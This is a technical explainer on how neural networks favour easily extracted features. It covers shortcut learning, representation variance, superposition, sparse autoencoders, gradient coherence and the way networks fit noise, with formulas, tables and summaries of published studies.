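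When the easy feature was no better than chance, the network used the hard one. By the time the easy feature was right 80 per cent of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard feature, although the hard feature was still right more often.

Using images of coloured, textured shapes, Hermann and Lampinen could predict before training which feature a network would favour. They trained a linear classifier to read colour, shape or texture from the upper layers of an untrained network. Colour was the easiest to read and texture the hardest. After training, the network favoured colour over shape when both predicted the label perfectly, and shape over texture when those two did. Training sometimes made the less favoured feature harder to read than it had been in the untrained network.

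*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. The experiments varied availability mainly by making one feature's signal larger than the other's. When the difference in size was large enough, networks relied more on the less predictive feature. For example, when one feature was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent, networks relied too heavily on the second if its signal was 64 times as large. The bias toward the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks and slight in networks with linear units.

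This last result differs from the two-layer linear example, in which the network relied mostly on the stronger feature, probably because the data differ. Either feature alone could remove nearly all the error in that example, but neither can in Hermann and colleagues' data, so error remains until a linear network has weighted both features about as well as possible.

For wide two-layer networks whose units output zero for negative totals, Hermann and colleagues derived which feature has more influence. It is the one with the larger product

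$$a\,\mu, \qquad \text{predictivity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

where *a* now stands for the size of the signal and *μ* for how far the feature's average in each class lies from zero. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a *μ* of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04. A feature that is right 85 per cent of the time therefore wins if its signal is more than 1.24 times as large. The formula relies on several approximations, and it gives only the direction of the preference. Near this point the difference in influence could be tiny.

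Size also matters in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a convolutional network relied on the circle's colour more than was justified, even when it was the less reliable indicator. This may be why networks often classify photographs by the background, which usually fills more of the picture than the object.

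### How many contradicting examples it takes

A shortcut loses its hold when enough training examples contradict it. Suppose an easy feature gives the wrong answer in a share *q* of the examples, while a hard one is always right. A network that uses only the easy feature does best if it is right about its own reliability and gives the class it indicates a probability of 1 − *q*. The average error that can still teach it the hard feature is then

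$$(1-q)\,q + q\,(1-q) = 2q(1-q)$$

The first term comes from examples that agree with the shortcut, where the network gives the correct label slightly too little probability, and the second comes from the exceptions, where it gives the wrong label high probability. Before training, the average error is 0.5.

| Examples that contradict the shortcut | Error left to teach the hard feature | Share of the starting value |
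|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 4% |
| 5% | 0.095 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 100% |

The exceptions account for half of the remaining error, however few there are. The first few also make the biggest difference, because without any exceptions the error falls to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues varied this share in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. They measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background on which the network was least accurate. They also tested the network on birds against a plain grey background.

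| Training images in which the background contradicts the bird | Worst-group accuracy | Same, on grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 0% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Worst-group accuracy nearly doubled when 5 per cent of the training images contradicted the easy feature. The researchers also trained networks on two-part pictures, like Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits and vehicles. When the easy half always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0 per cent on pictures where it did not match. When 1 per cent of the training pictures were exceptions, the networks learned the harder half well.

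Hermann and colleagues ran a similar test on Waterbirds with the bird's predictivity fixed at 0.99. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on pictures where the background contradicted the bird fell far more than it would for an ideal classifier with the same information. They reduced this drop without changing any frequencies by making the background less available, for instance by enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour.

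Predictivity and availability cannot always be separated in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the true label. It also reports that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, the availability measure can miss one that the network learns later than another.

The formula assumes that the network can reduce the error on the exceptions only by learning the hard feature. A large network can also remove that error by memorising the exceptions, without learning anything general. That would explain why a 5 per cent share of exceptions was enough for the network to learn the bird features but not Shah and colleagues' seven-band features, which are much harder to find than a bird's outline.

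### What the last layer can recover

In the Waterbirds table, a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background still identified 94 per cent of the worst group when the background was replaced with grey. The network had learned what birds look like, but it gave the background more weight when the bird and the background pointed to different labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept all the layers of such networks except the last and retrained that one on a small set of examples in which every group was equally common. They tested this on two image tasks and two text tasks:

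| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, because the misleading features help on most examples. The results were about as good as those of group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst and needs group labels for all the training data.

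According to Kirichenko and colleagues' own summary, later studies mostly supported this view. Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training produces internal features about as useful as those from specialised methods such as group DRO. Qiu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a balanced set of examples by retraining the last layer on held-out examples and giving more weight to those with a high loss, which often contradict the shortcut.

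Part of the success on these tasks may come from earlier training. The networks had already learned from large collections of photographs or text in which the shortcut was not tied to the label, so gradient starvation was less likely. But Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on the two-part pictures. Even when the easy half always matched the label, they could recover the harder half with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or a truck, where the gap in difficulty was largest.

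Retraining the last layer also helped less with networks that classify objects by texture. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary network classified by shape 21 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without natural textures raised this to 34 per cent, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.

In their binary task, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks retained much less of a suppressed feature. They could decode the hard feature from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and more powerful classifiers recovered little more. They could still decode the individual inputs that made up the feature, but not the comparison between them. An untrained image network already carries much information about shape and texture, and training can leave some of it intact. A comparison that a network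 doesn't compute before training has to be learned from the error, so it is more vulnerable to starvation.

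## How strongly frequent and early-learned features are represented

A network may represent some features far more strongly than others even when each feature has its own output, which prevents gradient starvation. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues with one easy and one hard feature, the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5 per cent, according to their follow-up paper, *Representation biases*.

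### Measuring the strength of a feature

Let φ(*I*) be the activity that an input *I* produces in a layer, and let *f*(*I*) be the value of a feature, both measured from their averages. A linear regression finds the weights **W** that best predict φ from *f*. The representation variance explained by the feature is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_I\|\mathbf{W}f(I)-\phi(I)\|^2}{\sum_I\|\phi(I)\|^2}$$

Lampinen and colleagues fitted the regressions on one set of held-out examples and calculated *R*² on another. They made the features statistically independent, so two features could not explain the same variance.

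For a yes-or-no feature, the formula has a simpler form. If a share *p* of the examples have the feature, **d** is the difference between the average activity with it and without it, and *V* is the total variance, then

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\|\mathbf{d}\|^2}{V}$$

The result therefore depends on how evenly the feature divides the examples and how far it shifts the activity. In the earlier two-unit example, "move" shifts the activity by 6 units, so the formula again gives 90 per cent (0.25 × 36 = 9, out of a total variance of 10).

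The easy and hard features each occurred in half of the examples, so *p*(1 − *p*) was the same for both. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means the easy feature moved the activity about 3.2 times as far as the hard one.

### Why the easy feature dominates

The easy feature has an advantage before training starts. A linear classifier could decode it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. During training, the network learned the feature almost at once, but the variance explained by the feature kept growing long afterwards, noticeably so while the network was learning the hard feature. In another experiment with four features per network, adding hard features tended to strengthen the representation of the easier ones, while adding easy features weakened that of the others.

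Learning order accounts for only part of the gap between how strongly networks represent easy and hard features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, it initially explained more of the variance in the representations, but the easy feature soon overtook it after they added the easy feature to training.

Another part of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. To compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can check that at least one is true but not both, or it can separately detect X without Y and Y without X. These methods produce different patterns of activity, and a regression on the final answer misses much of the intermediate computation.

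The researchers therefore ran a second regression using all 16 combinations of the four inputs behind the hard feature, which can capture any function of those inputs, including the intermediate steps. When the network learned both features together, the easy one still explained much more variance. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard inputs explained slightly more. Learning order and intermediate steps together account for the gap in these small networks. This correction would be very difficult in a language model because it requires retraining the model and knowing in advance which inputs each feature depends on.

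### Do common features get more than their share?

In the experiment on prevalence, each network learned two easy and two hard features. One of each kind was present in 50 per cent of the examples and the other in 10 per cent. The networks learned all four with perfect accuracy. On average over 32 random starts, the common feature of each kind explained more variance than the rare one.

This is compatible with the finding that features shared by every item do not help distinguish between items. The common features here were present in only half of the examples (*p* = 0.5), where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, while for a feature present in every example (*p* = 1) it is zero.

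The same factor, *p*(1 − *p*), could also produce some or all of the measured gap. It is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones, so if both moved the activity equally far, a common feature would explain 2.8 times as much variance as a rare one. Lampinen and colleagues do not correct for this in the paper or its appendices. Their result therefore shows that common features explain more of the variance, but not that they move the activity further. Dividing each feature's *R*² by *p*(1 − *p*) would show whether any gap remains.

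A two-layer linear network can learn a common feature faster than a rare one without representing it more strongly in the end. Suppose the network learns to copy two independent features from input to output, with all values measured from their averages. One feature is present in 50 per cent of examples and the other in 10 per cent. Each forms a mode of strength *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of examples that contain the feature. The strengths are therefore 0.25 and 0.09, and the network takes about 2.8 times as long to learn the rare feature. Once it has learned both, each moves the hidden activity by the same distance. The common feature still explains 74 per cent of the variance in that activity, and the rare one 26 per cent, because the common feature itself varies more across examples.

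The networks in the experiment were nonlinear and trained with cross-entropy, which keeps increasing the weights after the answers are right, so learning a feature earlier could have a more lasting effect there. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more gradient updates and so are learned earlier. However, examples without the feature also train its output, towards 0 instead of 1. Adding a feature present in 90 per cent of examples would test the two explanations. This feature should explain more variance than the one at 50 per cent if the number of examples with the feature matters, and about as much as the one at 10 per cent if *p*(1 − *p*) matters.

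### Exceptions in images and with dropout

The easiest feature to learn does not always explain the most variance in a network's representations. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to classify the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest feature, and the networks learned it first. In ordinary convolutional networks, it also explained the most variance. In residual networks, where each block of layers adds its output to its input, colour explained the most variance only briefly before shape overtook it.

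The preference for shape weakened when the networks chose between two classes of each feature instead of ten. When the researchers also added two irrelevant objects to each image, colour and texture explained more variance than shape. They suspect that residual connections favour features that cover a larger area, but they did not establish the cause.

The other main exception involves dropout, which switches off random units during training. Without dropout, networks favoured the easy feature with every optimiser tested. With moderate dropout, networks trained with Adam slightly favoured the hard feature, while those trained with SGD or AdaGrad still favoured the easy one. The reversal with Adam appeared only at the very end of training; the easy feature still dominated when accuracy on the hard feature was between 90 and 95 per cent. Transformers trained on sequences of letters favoured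 the same features with dropout as without it, even after training had converged, so the reversal may be limited to simpler networks.

Some influences on how strongly a feature is represented have little to do with its frequency or difficulty. Transformers that answered several questions in sequence represented the earlier answers more strongly. When they analysed English sentences, they represented which noun was the subject much more strongly than whether that noun was singular or plural, probably because the former has more possible answers.

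### Frequent facts in language models

Researchers cannot list all the features that a language model computes, so they have studied narrower questions about frequency. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked when a model represents a type of fact in a simple, linear way. For "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", let **s** be the activity for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and **o** the final activity from which the model predicts "trumpet". They tested whether one linear map,

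$$\mathbf{o} \approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$$

works for all musicians and their instruments. They estimated each map from eight examples, using the derivatives of the model's own computation. They then used the map to alter the activity for one musician so that the model should name another's instrument. The share of successful changes is the map's causality score.

They repeated this for 24 types of fact, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in the training text. The causality score correlated with that count at 0.82. It correlated less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59), so how often the two appear together seems to matter more than how common each name is.

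In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, types of fact whose pairs appeared together about 1,000 or more times on average almost always scored above 0.9. The threshold was about 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and about 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Some facts passed the threshold after only 41 billion of roughly 2 trillion training tokens, and the model already had good linear maps for them. The number of exposures therefore seems to matter more than the stage of training. But nobody varied the frequencies experimentally, and common types of fact may also be simpler in other ways.

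A model can also be accurate without such a map. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model named the constellation of a star correctly 84 per cent of the time when the prompt contained five examples, but the causality score was only 44 per cent. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the maps to estimate how often names appeared in the training text. For types of fact left out when fitting the estimator, about 70 per cent of the estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. When they fitted the estimator to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, 65 per cent of estimates were in that range, compared with 42 per cent for an estimator based on the model's probabilities and accuracy. The map-based estimator was barely better than guessing the average when used to estimate how often two names appeared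 together.

### Word embeddings learn one topic at a time

An older kind of language model shows more exactly what frequency does. Word2vec gives every word an embedding, a list of numbers, and trains it so that words that often occur near each other have similar lists. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the training of a simplified version. In it, the inner product of the embeddings of words *i* and *j* moves towards

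$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where *P*ᵢ is the frequency of a word and *P*ᵢⱼ is the frequency with which the two words occur near each other. If they occur together three times as often as chance would predict, the target is 1. If they occur together exactly as often as chance, it is 0.

The target measures how strongly words go together, regardless of how common they are. If a word becomes ten times rarer but keeps the same neighbours, *P*ᵢⱼ and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ both fall tenfold, so the target stays the same. A word such as "the", which occurs near almost everything, has targets close to 0, so it contributes little, much like "grow" in the four-item table.

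The embeddings learn the patterns in this matrix one after another, as a deep linear network does. A pattern of strength λ takes a time of about

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s_0^2}$$

where *s*₀ is its starting size in the embeddings. Suppose a topic consists of *n* words that all have a target of 1 with one another, including themselves, and 0 with all other words. Its strength is then *n*, so apart from the logarithm, the model learns a topic of 400 words four times as fast as one of 100.

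The simplified version of word2vec was trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings. Its three strongest patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth pattern, the words no longer had a recognisable theme. The simplified model solved 65 per cent of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68 per cent for word2vec, so it seems to preserve most of what matters in word2vec.

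Karkada and colleagues found that a relation such as the one between "went" and "going" depends mostly on a few strong patterns. As the embeddings acquire weaker patterns, they capture more of this relation at first, but later patterns add mostly noise.

Frequency matters less in these results than it does for facts in language models because the losses weight common examples differently. Karkada and colleagues weight the word pairs so that common pairs do not count for more than rare ones, and word2vec does something similar by skipping many occurrences of common words. Language models usually count every token equally. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* reports that with another weighting of a squared loss, a simplified language model learns all its patterns at the same time, so the order of learning depends on the weighting as well as the text.

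### More features than dimensions

The 200 dimensions of these embeddings leave room for only 200 patterns at right angles. Superposition, which lets directions overlap, makes room for more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a small network that compresses a list of features and then tries to restore it. If **w** is the direction of a feature and *b* a bias, the restored value of feature *i* is

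$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)f_j+b_i\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The sum in the middle is interference from other features. In one example, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, it kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When they were rarely present, it stored more than two.

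We can see why frequency matters by putting two independent yes-or-no features in a single dimension, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. If only the first is present, the hidden value is 1, and the outputs are 1 and 0, which is correct. The network makes an error only when both are present, because they cancel and both outputs become 0. The average squared error is therefore 2*p*₁*p*₂. If the network instead gives the dimension to the first feature and always outputs the average for the second, the error is *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). For a second feature present in 5 per cent of examples:

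| Frequency of the first feature | Error if they share | Error if the first has the dimension to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.0475 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.0475 |

Rare features can share a dimension with little interference because they seldom occur together. A feature present in more than about half of the examples occurs with its partner too often, so with these simple weights it should have its own dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that, in general, rare features are good candidates for superposition and frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

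How strongly a network represents a feature depends on more than the feature's frequency. Using the same data, Liu and colleagues could switch their toy model of scaling between weak and strong superposition by changing the penalty on large weights. Under strong superposition, a network with *m* dimensions gave long, nearly perpendicular vectors to about *m*²/2 features, mostly the more frequent ones. With 40 dimensions and 1,000 features, that would be about 800. Frequent features therefore get directions that overlap less with those of other features, but some overlap may remain.

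Measures of this exclusiveness can be misleading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) scores each feature by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, itself included. A feature of length 1 at right angles to the rest scores 1, and two opposite features score 0.5 each. But a feature of almost zero length can also score 1, so a feature that the network has dropped may appear to have its own dimension. One also has to check the feature's length to distinguish these cases.

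### When overlap helps

The features in these toy models occur independently, unlike words in real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to compress and restore lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They found that overlap between the directions of related words can make the restored values more accurate. "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, so when both occur in a passage, each helps the network restore the other.

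The network relied heavily on the other words in the input to restore words connected with the Beatles. It could barely restore "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but in real passages it could account for more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. The other words improved the result for 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles".

Pressure to keep a network's weights small favors such overlap. Storing *n* independent features at full strength requires a sum of squared weights of about *n*, but the sum need only be *m* if the features covary so strongly that *m* patterns describe them. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the hidden layer was small. The clusters weakened in a larger layer but returned when the researchers added a penalty on large weights.

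Frequency also affected how easily a decoder could recover the words. In a network with 800 hidden units, Prieto and colleagues could recover the 522 most frequent words with a linear decoder, while another 4,073 words required a nonlinear step to filter out interference. The frequent words may still share dimensions, because a linear decoder can undo some overlap. As the size of the hidden layer increased, the names of the months moved towards separate directions earlier than Roman numerals did. The two groups differ in both frequency and covariation, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

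### What the usual analyses miss

A feature that explains little variance can still be essential to what a network does. Lampinen and colleagues showed this in the network with one easy and one hard feature by adding or subtracting a feature's difference vector **d** in the hidden layer. This could reverse all the network's answers for that feature, and it affected answers for the other feature only when the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as its smaller **d** would suggest, so it may also be easier to disturb by accident.

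Principal component analysis, a common way to simplify network activity, finds the directions with the most variance. In the same network, the first two components showed only the easy feature. When the researchers kept just those two, the network could still compute the easy feature, but its answers for the hard feature stayed at chance level until they kept at least four. With each easy feature they added to the training task, the hard feature appeared one component later. A plot of the first two components would therefore make the network's computation look much simpler than it is.

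Representational similarity analysis compares two systems, such as a network and a brain, by comparing how far apart the same inputs are in each system's representations. Suppose a network computes an easy feature and a hard one, and the squared distance between two inputs is 10 if they differ only in the easy feature, 1 if only in the hard one, and 11 if in both. With one input for each of the four combinations of feature values, these distances correlate at 0.996 with those of a network that computes only the easy feature, and at −0.42 with those of a network that computes only the hard one. If the first network represented both features equally strongly, each correlation would be 0.5.

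Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. *Representation biases* applies this to neuroscience, where researchers often treat the similarity between two people's brain activity as the highest score a model could reach. If two people compute the same thing through different patterns of activity, that limit is too low, and a model can reach it without computing everything that both people compute. Researchers don't yet know whether brains favour simple features as these networks do.

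The imbalance can carry over to later training, so the simplicity bias described earlier can return even after a network has learned the harder feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden activity of networks that had already learned both features. When the two features predicted the new label equally well and very reliably, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

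Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate features in superposition. They encode a layer's activity in a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstruct the original activity. Lampinen and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders may also favour features with high variance, because their training minimises squared reconstruction error. They did not test this, but a simple calculation supports it.

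Suppose a feature moves the activity by a distance *d* whenever it is present, in a direction that no other feature uses. If an autoencoder unit represents it with strength *a* and pays a penalty *c* per unit of strength, the cost each time is

$$(d-a)^2 + c\,a$$

The best strength is *d* − *c*/2, so the autoencoder does not represent any feature with *d* below *c*/2, however common it is. For a feature with larger *d*, the unit reduces the average loss by *p*(*d* − *c*/2)². Frequency matters when there are too few units for all the features. Suppose an easy feature has ten times the variance of an equally common hard one, which means it moves the activity about 3.2 times as far. If *c* = 1 and the hard feature has *d* = 1, representing the easy feature reduces the loss about 28 times as much, so the penalty increases the imbalance.

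*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) tries to cover a wider range of frequencies by giving groups of autoencoder units different targets for how often they should be active. In its theoretical analysis, a unit is most likely to learn a feature of frequency *f* if the unit's target lies between *f* and roughly √*f*. For a feature in one of every 10,000 examples, that means a target between 0.01 and roughly 1 per cent. This could help an autoencoder find rare features, but it does not enlarge a feature with a small *d*.

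## What consistent and inconsistent features imply for generalisation

A network can learn a feature quickly and represent it strongly but still do badly on examples outside its training set. Large networks can memorise randomly assigned labels perfectly, yet the same networks trained in the same way on correct labels also do well on new examples, so the difference must come from the data. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that generalisation depends on how well the weight changes produced by different training examples agree.

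Gradient descent follows the average of the examples' gradients, so the weights change most in directions where many gradients add up. Chatterjee argues that removing any one example would barely weaken a change that many examples support, so that change should also help similar examples that the network never saw. A change supported by only one example would disappear if that example were removed. This argument draws on algorithmic stability, a branch of learning theory which shows that if a trained model hardly depends on any single training example, its average error on new data is close to its training error.

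*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates the idea with a one-layer linear model and four training examples. In the "random" dataset, each example has only an input of its own. In the "real" dataset, all examples also share an input, which always has the same sign as the correct answer. If the weights start at zero, the shared weight grows four times as fast as each of the others, because all four examples push it the same way. Training ends with the shared weight at 0.8 and each example's own weight at 0.2.

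The model's output for a fifth example, whose own input was not in the training data, is 80 per cent of the correct answer. If we leave one of the four examples out of training, the model's output for that example falls from 1 to 0.75. In the random dataset, the output is 0 for both the fifth example and the one we left out.

Adding a second layer strengthens the effect through the feedback loop between layers. If each input passes through two trainable weights that start at 0.01, the shared input eventually supplies about 99.9 per cent of the answer.

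### How many examples one step helps

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure gradient agreement by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the *m* individual gradients:

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\bar{\mathbf{g}}\|^2}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\mathbf{g}_i\|^2}$$

α is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 1/*m* if they are all at right angles. Multiplying α by *m* gives the number of examples that each example helps on average, including itself. That number is 1 in the random dataset. In the real dataset, α is 1.25/2 = 0.625, so each example helps 2.5 examples. It helps itself fully and each of the other three by half, because half of its squared gradient belongs to the shared input.

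Chatterjee first tested the hypothesis by shuffling the labels of 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a set of handwritten digits. A network with one hidden layer fitted every version perfectly, but it took longer when more labels were wrong, and it learned the correctly labelled digits before the mislabelled ones. When a quarter or half of the labels were shuffled, most of the fall in the loss came from the correctly labelled digits at first and from the mislabelled ones later.

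Chatterjee and Zielinski then measured α on a much larger scale. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, once on ImageNet photographs and once on images of pure noise with the same labels. It fitted both training sets almost perfectly. In a sample of 50,000 photographs, each example helped about 20 examples while the loss was falling, with a peak of about 40. Each noise image helped only one or two others.

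Agreement also explains why networks reliably learn some photographs before others. Photographs that a ResNet-50 learned early had higher agreement among themselves than those it learned late. When the researchers trained the network on one photograph at a time, it fitted both kinds equally fast. The network therefore learns the early photographs sooner because they have more in common with other photographs, not because each one is easier to fit.

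### Removing changes that few examples support

If weakly supported changes cause memorisation, removing them should prevent it. Chatterjee tested this by clipping the most extreme gradients for each weight in each batch of 100 examples. When at least the two highest and two lowest gradients were clipped, training accuracy on the digits no longer rose above the share of correct labels.

Because clipping takes a lot of computation in large networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski instead split each batch into three parts and, for each weight, used the median of the three average gradients. They tested this on ImageNet with half the images replaced by noise. Ordinary training fitted both halves, but with the median the network learned the photographs and hardly any of the noise.

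| Training images | Accuracy gap, ordinary average | Accuracy gap, median of three |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 47.2 points | 43.3 points |
| Half photographs, half noise | 77.1 points | 25.9 points |

The experiment is good evidence that networks need weakly supported changes to memorise noise. But on ordinary photographs, using the median closed less than a tenth of the gap between training and test accuracy, so either most of that gap has another cause or the median leaves many weakly supported changes in place.

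Using the median to remove noise also slows the learning of real features that are rare. Suppose a feature appears in a share *p* of the parts and gives the same gradient each time. The median is zero unless at least two of the three parts contain the feature, which happens with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.1, the feature's average gradient falls from 10 per cent of its full size to 2.8 per cent. For *p* = 0.01, it falls from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

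### Weaknesses of the measure

Gradient agreement does not always separate real data from random data. When Chatterjee and Zielinski used AlexNet, an older image network, each noise image helped as many as 40 others at the peak. But agreement in the first layer was close to its minimum, which suggests that the network memorised the images there. Once the first layer has memorised the examples, the later layers can treat them all alike, so the gradients in those layers agree and raise the average over the whole network.

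Chatterjee and Zielinski also proved a bound on the difference between training and test loss. The bound shrinks as α grows, but they call it extremely loose. For their ResNet-50, α was about 0.0004 on photographs and 0.00004 on noise. The bound contains the factor √(1 − α), which differs by only about 0.02 per cent between the two, so it cannot explain the difference in generalisation they observed.

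A high value can also come from repeated examples rather than a shared pattern. If we show each of the four random examples twice, each example helps two, itself and its copy, but the model learns nothing that applies to a fifth.

Researchers disagree about which examples to compare. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) criticises a closely related measure for treating all pairs of examples equally, regardless of class, and instead averages the agreement within each class. Chatterjee and Zielinski reply that comparisons within classes do not extend naturally to tasks without classes, such as predicting a number.

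The measure also changes during training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient once a network classifies the rest correctly. It also quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski's earlier conclusion that the connection between agreement and generalisation "is complicated".

### Learning real patterns before noise

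Linear networks allow a more exact account, because we can calculate how noise changes each mode. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, started from a linear rule with a few modes, added random noise to its outputs and trained a deep linear network on the result. Let *A* be the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, and scale the noise so that its own modes have strengths between 1 − √*A* and 1 + √*A*. In a large dataset, a real mode of strength *s* appears in the noisy data with strength

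$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sqrt{(1+s^2)(A+s^2)}}{s} \quad \text{if } s > A^{1/4}$$

A weaker mode leaves no trace that the network can distinguish from noise. This threshold resembles the one for category coherence.

For 100 inputs, 50 outputs and a starting strength of 0.001, the formulas give:

| Real strength | Strength in noisy data | Half learned at | Overlap with the real pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
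| 3 | 3.25 | 1.24τ | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 1.64τ | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.15τ | 0.29 |
| 0.84 or less | 1.71 | 2.18τ | 0 |

The last row also describes the strongest noise mode. The network learns the two strong modes long before the noise, so both training and test error fall at first. Later it fits the noise, and test error rises while training error keeps falling.

Early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits the noise, can greatly reduce test error. Suppose the rule has a single mode of strength 2. A network with at least 50 hidden units, trained to the end, reproduces all the noise, and its test error is 12.5 times that of a network that always outputs zero. If training stops at the best moment, its test error can be about a third of the zero-output network's, provided its starting weights are small enough that the noise modes have barely begun to grow by then.

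The same calculation explains why networks learn random labels more slowly. Randomising the outputs spreads the strength of the real modes over all 50 modes. For a rule with one mode of strength 3, the strength of the strongest mode falls from 3.25 to about 1.85, and the network takes 2.03τ instead of 1.24τ to learn half of that mode.

### When early stopping discards real features

In the table, the network learns the mode of strength 1 only 0.03τ before the strongest noise. Stopping training early enough to exclude most of the noise therefore also excludes most of that mode, even though the mode is real.

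Even well above the threshold, no single stopping time is best for every mode. Noise inflates each mode and tilts it away from the real pattern, so test error is lowest when the network learns the mode at somewhat less than its strength in the data. For the mode of strength 3, the best value is 2.75, which the network reaches at 1.51τ. By then the mode of strength 2 has reached only 0.83, about half its best value of 1.63. If training continues, the weaker mode improves while the stronger one overfits.

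Lampinen and Ganguli describe a method that sets each mode to its own best strength and removes everything that looks like noise. They prove that it does at least as well as gradient descent stopped at the best time.

Training on a related task can also make a weak mode learnable. Suppose two tasks use the same input pattern, each with a strength of 0.84 and 50 outputs, so that neither is learnable alone. Trained together, they form one mode of strength 1.19, which is above the threshold of 1 for 100 outputs, so the network can learn both. If the tasks use different input patterns, joint training can instead slightly reduce performance on a well-learned task.

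Nonlinear networks in the same study also learned in stages before overfitting, but they began to overfit sooner than linear ones. Lampinen and Ganguli think this is because noise can couple to strong modes in a nonlinear network but not in a linear one. The delay between learning real patterns and fitting noise is therefore probably shorter in practice than these formulas predict.

### How much data a hidden feature needs

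Some features are hard to find because their corrections cancel exactly, even in noiseless data. Suppose the correct answer is *z*², where *z* is the input's component along some unknown direction. Inputs with *z* = 2 and *z* = −2 have the same answer, so they push a weight in that direction by equal and opposite amounts. The average gradient therefore contains no information about the direction, even though the direction determines every answer.

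Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied when two-layer networks can find the input directions that determine the answer. They call a direction easy if averages reveal it and hard otherwise. When the answer depends on two inputs and stays the same if we swap them, the sum of the inputs is generally easy and their difference hard. They proved that in very large problems, the network's weights are almost perpendicular to the hard directions after any fixed number of gradient steps.

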